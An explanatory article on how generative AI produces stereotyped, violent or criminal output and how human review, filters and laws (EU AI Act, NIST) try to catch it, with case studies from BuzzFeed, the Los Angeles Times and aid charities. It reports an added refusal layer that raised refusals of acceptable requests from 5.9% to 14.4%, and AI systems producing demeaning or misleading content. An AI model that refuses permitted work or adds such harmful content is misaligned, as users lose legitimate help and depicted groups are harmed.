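# Stereotyped and violent output from generative AI, and human review as a safeguard

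## Harmful output and the points where a person can check it

A generator is an AI system, such as the chatbot ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, that produces new text, images or video in response to a request, called a prompt. Some of this output repeats stereotypes, encourages violence or breaks the law. One common safeguard is human review, in which a person looks at the output and can act on it. The reviewer may be an editor who approves an illustration, a contractor who scores answers for a developer, or an employee who reads conversations that software has flagged. Reviewers may see all of the output or very little of it, and some see it only after the audience has.

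### How a generator produces its output

Generators learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Developers collect more text, pictures and sound than anyone could go through in a lifetime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists the public internet, partner companies, users and human trainers as sources of training data.

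A text-generating system learns by predicting the next word in a passage, over and over. Each time, it assigns a probability to every candidate word, and an algorithm then slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network (its "weights") to make the actual next word more likely. To answer a prompt, the trained system calculates probabilities for the next word or word fragment, picks one of the more likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats.

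Suppose that 90% of the sentences in the training text that begin "The nurse said that" continue with "she". A well-trained generator will give "she" a probability of about 90%. If the system always picks the most likely word, it will write "she" every time. The probability measures how often a word comes next in the training text, not whether the result is fair or lawful.

Many picture generators use a method called diffusion. In training, developers add random noise to captioned pictures, and the network learns to remove it. Given a prompt, the system starts from pure noise and removes it step by step to form a picture that fits the words. Other systems build a picture piece by piece, much as a text generator builds a sentence. Either way, the generator has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out. The prompt "A CEO at a desk" doesn't specify age, sex, skin colour or clothes, but a realistic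 picture needs all of them, so the generator bases them on patterns in its training pictures. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) points out that such collections may contain social stereotypes and hierarchies, which the system can then reproduce.

### Three kinds of harmful output

A stereotype is a fixed, oversimplified belief about a group, such as that scientists are men. According to the codebook in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), over-representing a group, under-representing it or leaving it out can all lead to harmful stereotyping. In an example from Hao, Kumar and colleagues, the prompt "CEO" returns people of only one gender presentation. Researchers class this as representational harm, meaning harm done by how a group appears, as distinct from a decision that denies someone a job or a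 loan. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) also includes demeaning or erasing a group in this category. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues describe a case of erasure in *Going PLACES* (2026), where a participant in a test in Ghana asked for a picture of a surgeon from the Ewe, a West African people, performing heart surgery. The picture showed a white man operating on a sheep.

Violent output praises, urges or assists violence. A chatbot produces it by telling an angry user that the neighbour deserves a beating, but not by summarising a murder trial. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a standard safety test from the industry association MLCommons, makes the same distinction. It allows a response to describe violent crime but not to "enable, encourage, or endorse" it, and it allows a character in a story to urge on an accomplice, though the chatbot itself may not. Picture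 filters often look for blood and injury instead. Such a filter would block a truthful battlefield scene but allow a cheerful, bloodless poster that invites people to join a mob.

Criminal output either helps someone commit an offence, as with a message that poses as a customer's bank and asks for a password, or is unlawful in itself. Sexual images of children are the clearest example of the second kind, and the AILuminate standard's usual allowance for description does not apply to them. Participants in India flagged images of peacocks as pets because keeping peacocks is illegal there, but an image of an illegal act is not necessarily illegal to publish. A reviewer therefore needs to know some law and which country's law applies.

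These categories overlap, since a text that endorses attacks on an ethnic group is violent, hateful and in many places criminal, but they do not get equal attention. Ghosh and colleagues list bias among the hazards that the first version of their standard leaves out, and OpenAI's published safety results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 have separate rows for hate, violence, extremism and self-harm but none for stereotypes.

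### Harm the user asked for and harm the generator added

Some users want harmful output and ask for it. Others make an innocent request and get something worse than they asked for. Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, give the second case an exact form. If H(t) is the harm score of the prompt and H(i) the harm score of the resulting image, harm amplification occurs when

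H(i) > H(t) + τ

where τ is a margin that allows for small differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of 0.3, a prompt that scores 0.1 and an image that scores 0.7 count as amplification. A prompt at 0.7 with an image at 0.8 does not, although the image is more harmful, because the user asked for most of it. The paper leaves the size of the margin to whoever runs the product. One of its examples is the prompt "Person venting frustration", for which the generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 made a picture more harmful than the words.

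Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues treat stereotype amplification separately from output that is unsafe in the usual sense of violent or sexual, because a picture can reinforce a belief about a group without being either. In both cases, a person or an automated system has to examine the output as well as the prompt. Checking prompts can stop a user who asks for something vile, but it can't catch harmful output from an innocent prompt.

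### From training to audience

Developers describe their safeguards as layers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, for example, covers policy, training, testing, and enforcement while people use the chatbot. A person can check for harmful output at five points in this process.

**Rating outputs for training.** After the first round of training, developers refine the system with human feedback. They pay raters to score or compare outputs, and further training rewards the system for producing more of the kind raters prefer. Ratings change the odds of similar output later but don't stop any output from reaching an audience. They also affect only the quality raters were asked about, so a score for sharpness doesn't reflect who is in the picture. Raters also produce the labelled examples used to train filters. For AILuminate, three raters labelled each sampled response, and the majority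 decided the label.

**Testing before release.** In red teaming, testers deliberately look for prompts that make the system fail. Rastogi and colleagues recruited students at four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India, showed them twelve images for each prompt they wrote, and collected 26,139 prompt-image pairs that the students judged harmful. "Stereotype and bias" was the most frequent type of harm. An audit collects many outputs under fixed conditions and measures patterns across them. People cannot judge all of this material by hand. The official AILuminate test, for example, has 12,000 prompts. Ghosh and colleagues consider human judgement typically the best available, but they found it too slow to scale and hard to repeat, so they had a group of language models judge the responses and people check a small share. A tester who finds a fault at this stage can still delay the release,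 but the tests cover only a sample of what users will later ask for.

After release, software does most of the checking. An output filter scores generated content for banned categories and blocks or flags it. The filter described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation information for developers* (2026) returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, one automatic check can refuse the prompt, another can block what goes into the generator, and a last one examines the finished picture before the user sees it. When a chatbot answers, usually no person reviews the answer between the filter and the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that much of the oversight then falls to the user, whom the company tells to check the answer.

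**Pre-publication review.** An organisation that publishes AI output, such as a newspaper or a charity, can hold everything back until a person approves it. Some laws and many organisations' own rules call for this check. No other arrangement lets a reviewer see every item before the public does. It is also slow, and a reviewer who has seen many acceptable drafts in a row may develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

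In **flagged-content review**, a person sees only what a filter or a user has marked as suspect. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* states that the company's experts review material only when a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, flags potential abuse. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* states that people examine all flagged content and report confirmed abuse material to the American clearing house for such cases. Even an excellent reviewer may never see harmful content that the filter missed.

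**Handling complaints.** Users can report output that the filters missed, and they can appeal when a filter or an employee has wrongly penalised them. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages have separate entries for reports and appeals. By the time a report arrives, someone has already seen the output and may have copied it. Complaints work better for threats, which give the recipient something definite to report, than for stereotypes, because a user who receives one picture of a male CEO has little to complain about.

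### Misses, false alarms and agreement

If 50 of 1,000 outputs are harmful and a filter flags 40 of them, its miss rate, the share of harmful outputs it lets through, is 20%. If it also flags 95 of the 950 harmless outputs, its false-alarm rate is 10%. The person who reviews the flagged outputs then has a queue of 135, about 70% of them harmless. Harmful output is usually rarer than in this example, which makes the harmless share of the queue even larger. Human reviewers also have a miss rate and a false-alarm rate.

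Published figures need careful reading because companies often divide the harmful results that get through by all the prompts in a test, not by all the harmful results. OpenAI reports that, with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in ChatGPT Images 2.5, showed an unsafe picture in 1.09% of cases, while the safeguards blocked 21.9%. Dividing the unsafe pictures shown by the total of shown and blocked cases gives a miss rate of roughly 4.7%. The same calculation gives about 4% for violence and gore and about 22% for assistance with wrongdoing. These are estimates, and the true rates are higher if some of the blocked prompts would have led to harmless pictures. OpenAI also warns of errors in the automatic labels and of uneven sample sizes.

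Reducing the amount of harmful output that a safeguard misses tends to increase false alarms. In the *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card*, OpenAI (2025) compared its image generator with and without an extra layer of refusals by the chatbot. The extra layer cut the rate of rule-breaking output from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised refusals of acceptable requests from 5.9% to 14.4%. Ghosh and colleagues similarly built their automatic judge to miss as little as possible and accepted a high rate of false alarms.

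Both rates presuppose that someone has settled which items are harmful, and people differ about that. As Mitchell and colleagues note, open-ended text often has no single correct answer to check against. Researchers therefore measure agreement between reviewers. Say two reviewers read the same 100 outputs and each marks 10 as harmful, but only 5 of these are the same. They agree on 5 harmful and 85 harmless outputs, which makes 90% raw agreement. That sounds impressive until one works out how often they would have agreed by luck. Two people who each mark a random tenth of the outputs will agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

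κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

On the conventional scale in *Harm is not Universal* (2026) that is only "moderate"; "substantial" begins at 0.61.

When three reviewers split two to one, the majority verdict hides a good deal of doubt. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for generated video with sound, scores such a split as one-third agreement, because only one of the three pairs of reviewers agrees. AI judges disagree too, and three of them were unanimous on only 62% of the benchmark's 32,592 outputs. People who examined the errors found that the judges had missed harm conveyed only by the combination of sound and picture.

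Reviewers can also agree and all be wrong, especially when they share a background. Some of the Nigerian participants in *Going PLACES* flagged a picture of a cat's eye as harmful because cats are associated with witchcraft in Nigeria. A panel that didn't know this would probably pass the picture unanimously. The rating study in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) partly allowed for this problem by asking raters separately how harmful a picture seemed to them and how harmful it might seem to others, and by letting them answer that they lacked the relevant cultural context.

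## Why rules and organisations ask for a human reviewer

A filter is faster and cheaper than a person and doesn't tire, so an organisation needs a reason to pay for human review. The usual argument covers what a person knows, what a filter lacks, who takes responsibility and how the system improves.

### The argument for human review

An output filter usually has no information about who will see an item, where they will see it, or what has just happened there. A picture of a crowd with torches may suit an advertisement for a winter festival, but it would be appalling in a town where a mob burned down a hostel the night before. A local editor would know about the fire. The Nigerian students who objected to a picture of a cat's eye had the same kind of local knowledge.

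Filters also detect only the categories that their developers defined. If the list covers violence, hate and sexual content but not stereotypes, a set of pictures in which every scientist is a white man will pass. A human reviewer can object to something that nobody put on a list. Language models have narrowed this gap, because operators can ask them open questions, such as whether a picture might insult anybody. Operators still have to tell the model about the audience and the current situation.

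Somebody must also answer for what an organisation publishes. Unlike software, an editor can apologise to a family, defend a decision in court or lose their job, and so has a motive to look closely before approving anything. This is only an argument for having a responsible person, who may be no better than a filter at spotting harm.

Finally, a reviewer's findings can help to correct the system. An editor who rejects eight pictures of nurses because they all show women can change the prompt or complain to the developer, who can adjust the training. Careless review can also influence training. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which using AI weakens people's oversight and further training on their feedback then reinforces the weakness.

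All this shows that a human reviewer can add to what a filter does. Whether the reviewer does so depends on their task, and the rules differ in how closely they define that task.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the output. They must also be able to intervene, and to override, reverse or disregard the output.

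"High-risk" is a legal category, and most generated text and pictures fall outside it. It covers stand-alone systems in fields listed in an annex to the Act, including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI built into products already subject to EU safety law. Euronews (2025) gives the examples of analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications. An employer who uses a text generator to rank job applicants would therefore need a system that meets Article 14, but a newspaper that uses a picture generator to illustrate a story about job applicants would not, even if the picture contained a crude stereotype. Article 14 is mainly a safeguard against bad decisions about people and does little about representational harm.

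It does not apply yet either. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a delay. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

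The same amendment added two bans. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, explains that from 2 December 2026 nobody may market or use AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material. Legislators banned these systems instead of relying on a person to check their output.

### Article 50(4) and the exemption for edited text

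Article 50(4) matters more to publishers, and it has applied since 2 August 2026. Organisations that use AI must label deep fakes, as well as AI-generated or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if it has been through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The 2026 amendment did not delay this duty. Its grace period, which ended on 2 December 2026, applied only to developers' separate duty to mark generated content.

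The European Commission (2026) explained these terms in guidelines published on 20 July. "Public interest" is broad and includes politics, public health, the environment, consumer safety and any scientific or cultural development open to public debate. An AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision counts, but a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user does not.

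Human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text. They must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that an editor-in-chief or a similar authority can approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, and exercises that control in practice. A spell-check does not qualify, nor does an automated review, a quick approval without real engagement or the mere existence of an editorial policy. In one of the Commission's examples, a website fails because a second AI system edits the articles and a human editor then checks only the grammar.

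The exemption also depends on when the review takes place. Suppose an editor approves an article and software then rewrites it to fit a phone screen. If the rewriting changes the substance, the exemption lapses and the article needs a label, unless someone reviews it again.

Whoever holds editorial responsibility must bear the ultimate legal responsibility for publication, and the Commission wants their identity and contact details to be easy to find. A publisher that wrongly omits the label risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although for smaller firms the limit is the lower of the two. The Commission calls its guidelines a "first interpretation", and courts may read the article differently. The law firm Stephenson Harwood already recommends that companies review their contracts with agencies, journalists and distributors, so that whoever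 has the power to decide also has the duty to label.

This is the most detailed official description of human review for generated content in the EU, but its purpose is to prevent deception. A reviewer could verify every sentence of a crime report and still approve a text that mentions suspects' nationality only when they are foreign, because the minimum requirements do not include checking for this. Because review replaces the label, a poor review leaves readers with neither a competent check nor a warning.

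The exemption does not extend to pictures. A deep fake needs a label even if an editor has approved it. The term means realistic generated content that resembles real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. The label may be less obtrusive on works that are evidently artistic or satirical. A picture of an invented scientist who resembles nobody in particular may not be a deep fake, in which case Article 50(4) requires neither a label nor a reviewer. The European Commission points out that labelling an unlawful picture does not make it lawful.

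### NIST's profile for generative AI

American guidance covers stereotypes and violence more directly, but it is voluntary. In July 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published a profile for generative AI titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1). It describes twelve risks and suggests actions against them.

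In its discussion of harmful bias, NIST reports that picture generators asked for CEOs, doctors, lawyers and judges show too few women, people from racial minorities and people with disabilities. The generators also have trouble avoiding a stereotype when the prompt explicitly asks for something else, which weakens the common advice to simply write better prompts. NIST recommends tests with prompts that give little context, such as "leader" or "bad guys", because the generator then has to supply the details of the person. It also suggests having people label a sample of real output by hand to estimate how often the output demeans a group.

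NIST's entry on dangerous, violent or hateful content covers material that threatens, incites or glorifies violence, and advice to harm oneself or break the law. Many systems restrict their output, but NIST warns that they can still make harmful recommendations when a prompt is new or less explicit. Refusing is also risky, because people who tell a chatbot about their distress react badly to an unhelpful answer. Stereotypes appear in this entry as well as under bias because demeaning content may contribute to violent behaviour.

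NIST's profile says that generative AI may need additional human review, record-keeping and management oversight. Its suggested actions include human moderation "where appropriate", in line with the social and cultural norms of the place of use and in settings where AI performs poorly. It also suggests that organisations evaluate the problematic content users report, use the findings in updates, and verify that the people who monitor reports can judge the system's performance and escalate problems promptly. NIST lists automation bias among the problems that can arise when people work with AI, and says it can worsen harmful bias.

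In the profile's tables, NIST links content filters to harmful bias and violent content, but links human moderation only to "Human-AI Configuration", its heading for problems in how people and AI work together. The profile gives no staffing level, acceptable miss rate or definition of an adequate review, so an organisation could follow it carefully and still have only one overworked moderator.

NIST does not appear to have revised the profile. In mid-2026 its web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed the July 2024 version of the profile and listed the framework itself as under revision. According to the online edition of the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That instruction concerns the framework rather than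 the profile and does not name harmful bias, so it is unclear whether the profile's passages on stereotyped pictures would survive a revision.

### Ben Green's objection

All these rules assume that a person in the right position will notice what is wrong. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies on software that helps officials make decisions. He argued that people often cannot do what the policies expect, since they accept bad advice from a system and sometimes overrule good advice. Because the policies assume otherwise, he argued, they make flawed systems look safe and shift responsibility from the agencies and vendors that chose the system to the employee who operates it.

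This could happen with generated content. For example, a company could give a contractor 1,000 pictures a day to approve. If a racist one got through with the contractor's name on the approval, the company could announce that the contractor had failed to follow the guidelines, even though the company chose the generator and set the pace.

Mitchell and colleagues, who cite Green, give further reasons to doubt human oversight. They argue that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but rarely consider whether anyone could realistically do it at every decision. They point to anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own, and to studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. They also cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that the more a machine does,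 the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures, which she called an irony of automation. Their main subject is AI agents, which carry out long series of actions faster than a user can follow. An editor with one picture on the screen has an easier task, so the argument applies less to pre-publication review than to a moderator's constant queue.

Organisations can still design review around these weaknesses and test whether it works. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses that make people think, and employers to rotate reviewers, keep up their expertise and train them to recognise fatigue. A reviewer could also record a verdict before seeing the filter's score, to reduce anchoring.

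In principle, a supervisor can easily test a reviewer by hiding pictures already known to be harmful in the normal queue, 40 in the morning and 40 in the late afternoon. If the reviewer stops 30 in the morning but only 20 in the afternoon, the miss rate has risen from 25% to 50%, and the shift is probably too long. Controlled experiments can test reviewers in a similar way, as one for the European Commission did with people overseeing a biased AI.

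Green would accept much of this. He proposed that agencies should have to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. But no improvement to the reviewer's screen can settle his objection about blame. Article 50(4) helps a little, because a publishing company can hold editorial responsibility itself, though the Commission's guidelines also accept an individual in that role.

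### Five conditions for effective review

The rules and the objections to them suggest five conditions for human review. A review that does not meet all five is unlikely to catch harm.

1. **The reviewer sees the content.** Someone who receives only flagged items cannot stop what the filter missed. Someone who sees one picture at a time may have no way to know that the last fifty surgeons were all men.

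2. **The reviewer is asked to look for harm.** An editor told to check facts will check facts and may look no further. The instructions have to mention stereotypes, incitement and illegality if the organisation expects anyone to report them.

3. **The reviewer can recognise it.** This may take knowledge of a language, a country's law or a local insult. The European Commission requires relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and NIST recommends varied backgrounds and an awareness of local culture for the teams that test a system before release.

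4. **The reviewer has time.** A person who must clear 1,000 items in an eight-hour shift has less than 29 seconds for each, without a break. The Commission's guidelines rule out cursory approval but set no minimum time.

5. **The reviewer has the power to stop it.** Before publication, this means the authority to reject or change an item, and to do so without a penalty for missing the deadline. After publication, it means the authority to take the item down or to reach someone who can do so quickly. A moderator who can only add a comment to a file has noticed the harm but can't prevent it.

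## AI pictures and text published by newsrooms and charities

Newsrooms and charities can meet these five conditions more easily than most organisations. They publish few enough items for a person to look at each one, and they already employ people who can reject a picture or a paragraph. Even so, several published AI material between 2023 and 2025 that readers condemned as racist or demeaning.

### BuzzFeed's Barbies

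In July 2023, two weeks before the film *Barbie* opened, the entertainment site BuzzFeed ran a list of nearly 200 Midjourney pictures of the doll, one for each country. NextShark's *Buzzfeed’s AI-generated Barbies blasted for featuring blonde Asians, cultural inaccuracies* gives the list's title as "What AI Thinks Barbie Would Look Like Around the World".

The AI-generated Barbie for South Sudan carried a gun. Germany's wore military-style dress, and Koh quotes a reader who took her for an SS general in *A list of AI-generated Barbies from 'every country' gets blasted on Twitter*. Lebanon's stood on rubble, which readers connected with the explosion that wrecked much of Beirut in August 2020. Middle East Eye's *Barbie* reproduces a post in which one of these readers told BuzzFeed that the picture was "tone-deaf". Turk (2023) noted in *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes* that the dolls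 for Thailand, Singapore and the Philippines were blonde. Those for Qatar and Kuwait wore a headdress that only men wear in the Gulf.

Some of these faults would have taken much more knowledge to catch than others. Anyone can see the gun and the rubble, but a reviewer would have to know what happened in Beirut to understand the rubble. Another reader pointed out that the Vietnamese doll's collar crossed right over left, which is how people dress the dead in much of East Asia. Few editors in an American office would notice that. At five minutes a country, a proper check of 194 pictures would take about 16 hours, which is a lot for a light summer list. A quick look would have been enough to find the gun and the uniform.

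BuzzFeed's staff had the chance to review the pictures before publishing them. Someone had to request them from Midjourney, choose them and put them on the page, and that person or an editor could have left any of them out. Instead, the staff added a disclaimer saying that the pictures "reveal biases and stereotypes that currently exist within AI models" and were "not meant to be seen as accurate or full depictions of human experience".

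Accounts differ slightly on when the disclaimer appeared. Koh says that it preceded the list, and The Mary Sue's *An AI Program Imagined Barbies From Around the World* places it in the opening paragraphs. Turk writes that BuzzFeed "added a disclaimer before taking it down entirely", which could mean that the disclaimer came later. The order matters because a disclaimer written after the complaints would not show that BuzzFeed knew of the problems when it published the list.

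If the disclaimer was there from the start, the staff knew that Midjourney produces stereotypes and expected some in this batch, but they may not have noticed the gun. They may have looked through the dolls, seen the stereotypes and decided that these were the point of the article. The title somewhat supports this reading. They may just as easily have added a general caution to pictures that nobody had examined closely.

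BuzzFeed's later response fits the second explanation better. It replaced the South Sudan picture with one that had no weapon and told Middle East Eye that the original "did not adhere to our editorial standards". If BuzzFeed had published the list to show AI bias, the gun would have been one of the best examples, and there would have been little reason to replace the picture. The statement suggests that BuzzFeed had a standard that covered the picture, but that nobody applied it until readers complained. The replacement also shows that the picture took little effort to correct.

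The New Arab's *AI-generated Barbies 'from MENA' met with backlash for 'racism' and 'cultural inaccuracies'* (2023) reports that the whole article was gone by 18 July. The disclaimer had been of little use to readers because it did not identify which of the pictures were misleading. Someone who knew nothing about Kuwait would still have come away with the wrong idea of what women wear there. The disclaimer also seems a poor excuse for the editors, since an editor who expects stereotypes in a batch of pictures has a particular reason to check each one.

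Human designers don't always avoid stereotypes either. Koh recalls that in 2013 Mattel, the company that makes Barbie, drew criticism for an official Mexican doll with a pink ruffled dress, a chihuahua and a passport, though every doll in that collection came with a passport. Local knowledge would not have settled every case. Middle East Eye reports that people argued over the Egyptian doll's skin colour, and some Egyptians defended the picture.

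### The Los Angeles Times and the Ku Klux Klan

On 3 March 2025, Patrick Soon-Shiong, the owner of the *Los Angeles Times*, announced an AI tool called Insights in *A letter to readers* (2025). Insights places an opinion piece on a scale from left to right, summarises its ideas and lists differing views with their sources. Soon-Shiong wrote that the paper's editorial staff do not create the analysis, and he asked readers to report errors. TheWrap reported in *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* that no editor or journalist reviewed the notes, including the offending text, before publication.

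The next day Insights added notes to a week-old column by Gustavo Arellano. He had argued that Anaheim, the Californian city where he grew up, should remember its Klan past, 100 years after Ku Klux Klan members were removed from its city council. According to one note, under the heading "Different views on the topic", local histories sometimes present the Klan of the 1920s as a product of "white Protestant culture" reacting to social change, "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". According to another, critics felt that attention to the old Klan distracts from Anaheim's present identity as a diverse city.

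Ryan Mac, a reporter at the *New York Times*, spotted the notes and posted about them, and the *Los Angeles Times* took them off the column within hours. When CNN interviewed Soon-Shiong that day, he had not read the column or the notes. Reilly reports in *The LA Times’ new AI tool sympathized with the KKK* that Soon-Shiong said the removal showed that the system had "checks and balances", although a journalist at another newspaper had spotted the notes.

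Soon-Shiong also said people oversaw the tool to some extent, but that its scale made it hard to validate every response in real time. That would be a good argument for a chatbot with millions of users, but Insights appeared only on opinion pieces. Newspapers normally edit these one at a time, so an editor could have read a few extra sentences with each. If older columns were the difficulty, the paper could have started with new ones.

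The paper's union had made much the same point. The Decoder's *LA Times AI tool lasts just one day before generating sympathetic view* quotes Matt Hamilton, vice chair of the Los Angeles Times Guild, as saying that "AI-generated analysis unvetted by editorial staff" would do little to increase trust in the media. He wanted the money to go to journalists, who had not had a cost-of-living rise since 2021. The union has an interest in saying so, but the paper was also losing people who could have done the vetting. In *The Guild Eagle*, the union's newsletter, Nelson thanks 48 journalists leaving in the latest round of buyouts and warns that the editorial board would have no writers left from April.

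Arellano didn't share the outrage. "AI actually got that right", he wrote on Twitter, in a reply that AsAmNews (2025) quotes at length. He said that people in Orange County, which includes Anaheim, had played down the 1920s Klan to the point of treating its members as basically anti-racists, and that he had covered the subject for a quarter of a century. In a second column on 7 March, he stressed the note's last four words, "minimizing its ideological threat", which describe his own complaint that local accounts make the Klan look less dangerous than it was.

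Much of the coverage left out the four words. CNN's report stopped just before them and presented the milder description of the Klan as the tool's own instead of attributing it to local histories. Hector Becerra, the paper's managing editor, was still annoyed about this a month later. In TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*, he insists that the note did not defend the Klan, but concedes that its wording was so passive and "almost, like, backwards" that some people misread it as too soft. Arellano called the phrasing "fuzzy and clumsy". He was harsher about the other two notes on his column, calling them "wildly out of context", according to UTS (2025).

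A fact-checker could therefore have approved the sentence. In *This Week in Schadenfreude*, a commentator who had written a graduate paper on the Klan in Anaheim judged the tool "vaguely in the ballpark" historically but very bad at nuance. The minimum check under Article 50(4) would probably not have stopped the sentence.

Readers took the note for a defence of the Klan largely because of where it appeared. It was listed under a heading for views that differed from Arellano's, and he saw the Klan as a stain on the city. Readers of such a list expect each item to disagree with him, and the note seemed to, because it began by describing the Klan as something other than a hate movement. The sentence qualified that description only in its last phrase, after many people had stopped reading. In the column itself, the same words would have looked like evidence for his case. The newsletter The Present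 Age called the note "not technically wrong" but said the Klan is the one group that doesn't need a devil's advocate.

So a reviewer has to consider both whether a sentence is true and how a hurried reader will take it where it appears. Suppose an editor had rewritten this one as "Some local histories play down the hatred that drove the Klan in the 1920s." That is clear, but it no longer differs from Arellano's view, so it doesn't belong under the heading and the editor would have had to cut it. Somebody might then also have asked whether a tool that looks for opposing views should run on a column against the Klan, which only the people in charge of the product could decide.

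Ordinary fact-checking would have helped with other notes. Insights labelled a column by the conservative commentator Scott Jennings centrist, and its counterarguments omitted Donald Trump's threat to withhold federal aid from Los Angeles after the wildfires. Reilly also describes a review in which Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism, found poor sources, duplicate citations and citations to articles that did not contain the cited point.

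Readers had to press a button to see the notes, so fewer people saw them on the page than the controversy suggests. Screenshots and news reports then spread the sentence to a much larger audience. The paper was still using Insights on other opinion pieces in April 2025.

### Pictures of poverty in charity campaigns

The charities' pictures passed through more deliberate hands. Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, had already studied how image generators depict global health. Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024), in *The elephant in the room*, printed what Midjourney made of the prompt "doctors help children in Africa": an elephant, as a doctor, supervising the children. By October 2025 Alenichev had collected more than 100 AI pictures that aid organisations had used in their own campaigns, according to Wilkins, in *Charities Using AI-Generated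 Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money*. (Another account says "hundreds".)

The pictures showed children with empty plates, cracked earth and other familiar signs of misery. Critics have long used the term "poverty porn" for photographs that display poor people's suffering to shock richer people into giving. Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025), in *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*, call the AI-generated version "poverty porn 2.0". Plan International, a children's charity, had used AI pictures in a campaign against child marriage. The United Nations had posted a video with AI "re-enactments" of sexual violence in conflict.

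Stock libraries, which sell ready-made pictures, offer many more such images. In *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, Benest (2025) describes finding a picture on one site of a young mother "amidst the chaos of war in Africa", with an undamaged café behind her. It was advertised as "powerful imagery for awareness campaigns". Other pictures showed "Asian children" swimming in rivers of waste, or white volunteers embracing grateful African children. Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro produced similar scenes of white volunteers later that year.

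People deliberately chose such pictures for charity appeals. They typed a prompt or searched an image library, saw a starving child and picked the picture because it looked like poverty. The stereotype made the picture useful to them, so a second reviewer with the same aim would have approved it too.

Alenichev says charities use synthetic pictures because they are cheap "and you don't need to bother with consent". Benest, deputy director of the International Broadcasting Trust, adds that a charity has no photographer to hire, no trip to arrange, no security risk to manage and no duty of care to the person in the picture. Cuts to British and American aid had left fundraising teams short of money just when they needed a constant supply of pictures for social media.

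In 2026, a University of East Anglia study of 171 AI images from 17 organisations found that some see invented people as a way to protect real ones, since a survivor of violence may suffer again in front of a camera. This is a serious argument for using AI images of people in campaigns about sexual violence or child marriage. It doesn't justify showing those people as helpless, and it has little bearing on a stock picture of cracked earth.

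Consent protects privacy, and it also gives people some control over how they are shown. A mother who has to agree to a photograph can refuse to pose with an empty bowl, or ask the charity not to use the picture in which her child is crying. She is in effect a reviewer who knows the place and has a personal interest in how it looks. An organisation that uses an AI-generated picture of a mother avoids the consent paperwork, but it also loses the review that a real mother would have provided.

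*Assembling a global health image*, a study based on interviews with photographers, describes how criticism of older aid photography had already led organisations to set up communication teams responsible for ethically sensitive pictures. Some photographers complained that these teams had become too strict and would no longer let them show reality. Many charities also have guidelines against dehumanising photographs, so staff could reject a picture and often had a written standard to judge it by. Some may have thought that a rule for photographs did not cover pictures of people who don't exist. Health Action International, a health charity that condemned the trend, suspected others of looking for loopholes. It added a section on AI to its own image policy and kept the principle that pictures of people should be fair and accurate and should "serve to counter stereotypes".

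The UN's video was taken down after *The Guardian* asked about it, while Plan International's video was still online when PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025) appeared. Adobe, which runs one of the largest stock libraries, did not comment. Joaquín Abela, the chief executive of Freepik, another large library, put the responsibility on his customers. He said that policing the pictures was "like trying to dry the ocean" and that nobody can do anything if customers around the world want images a certain way.

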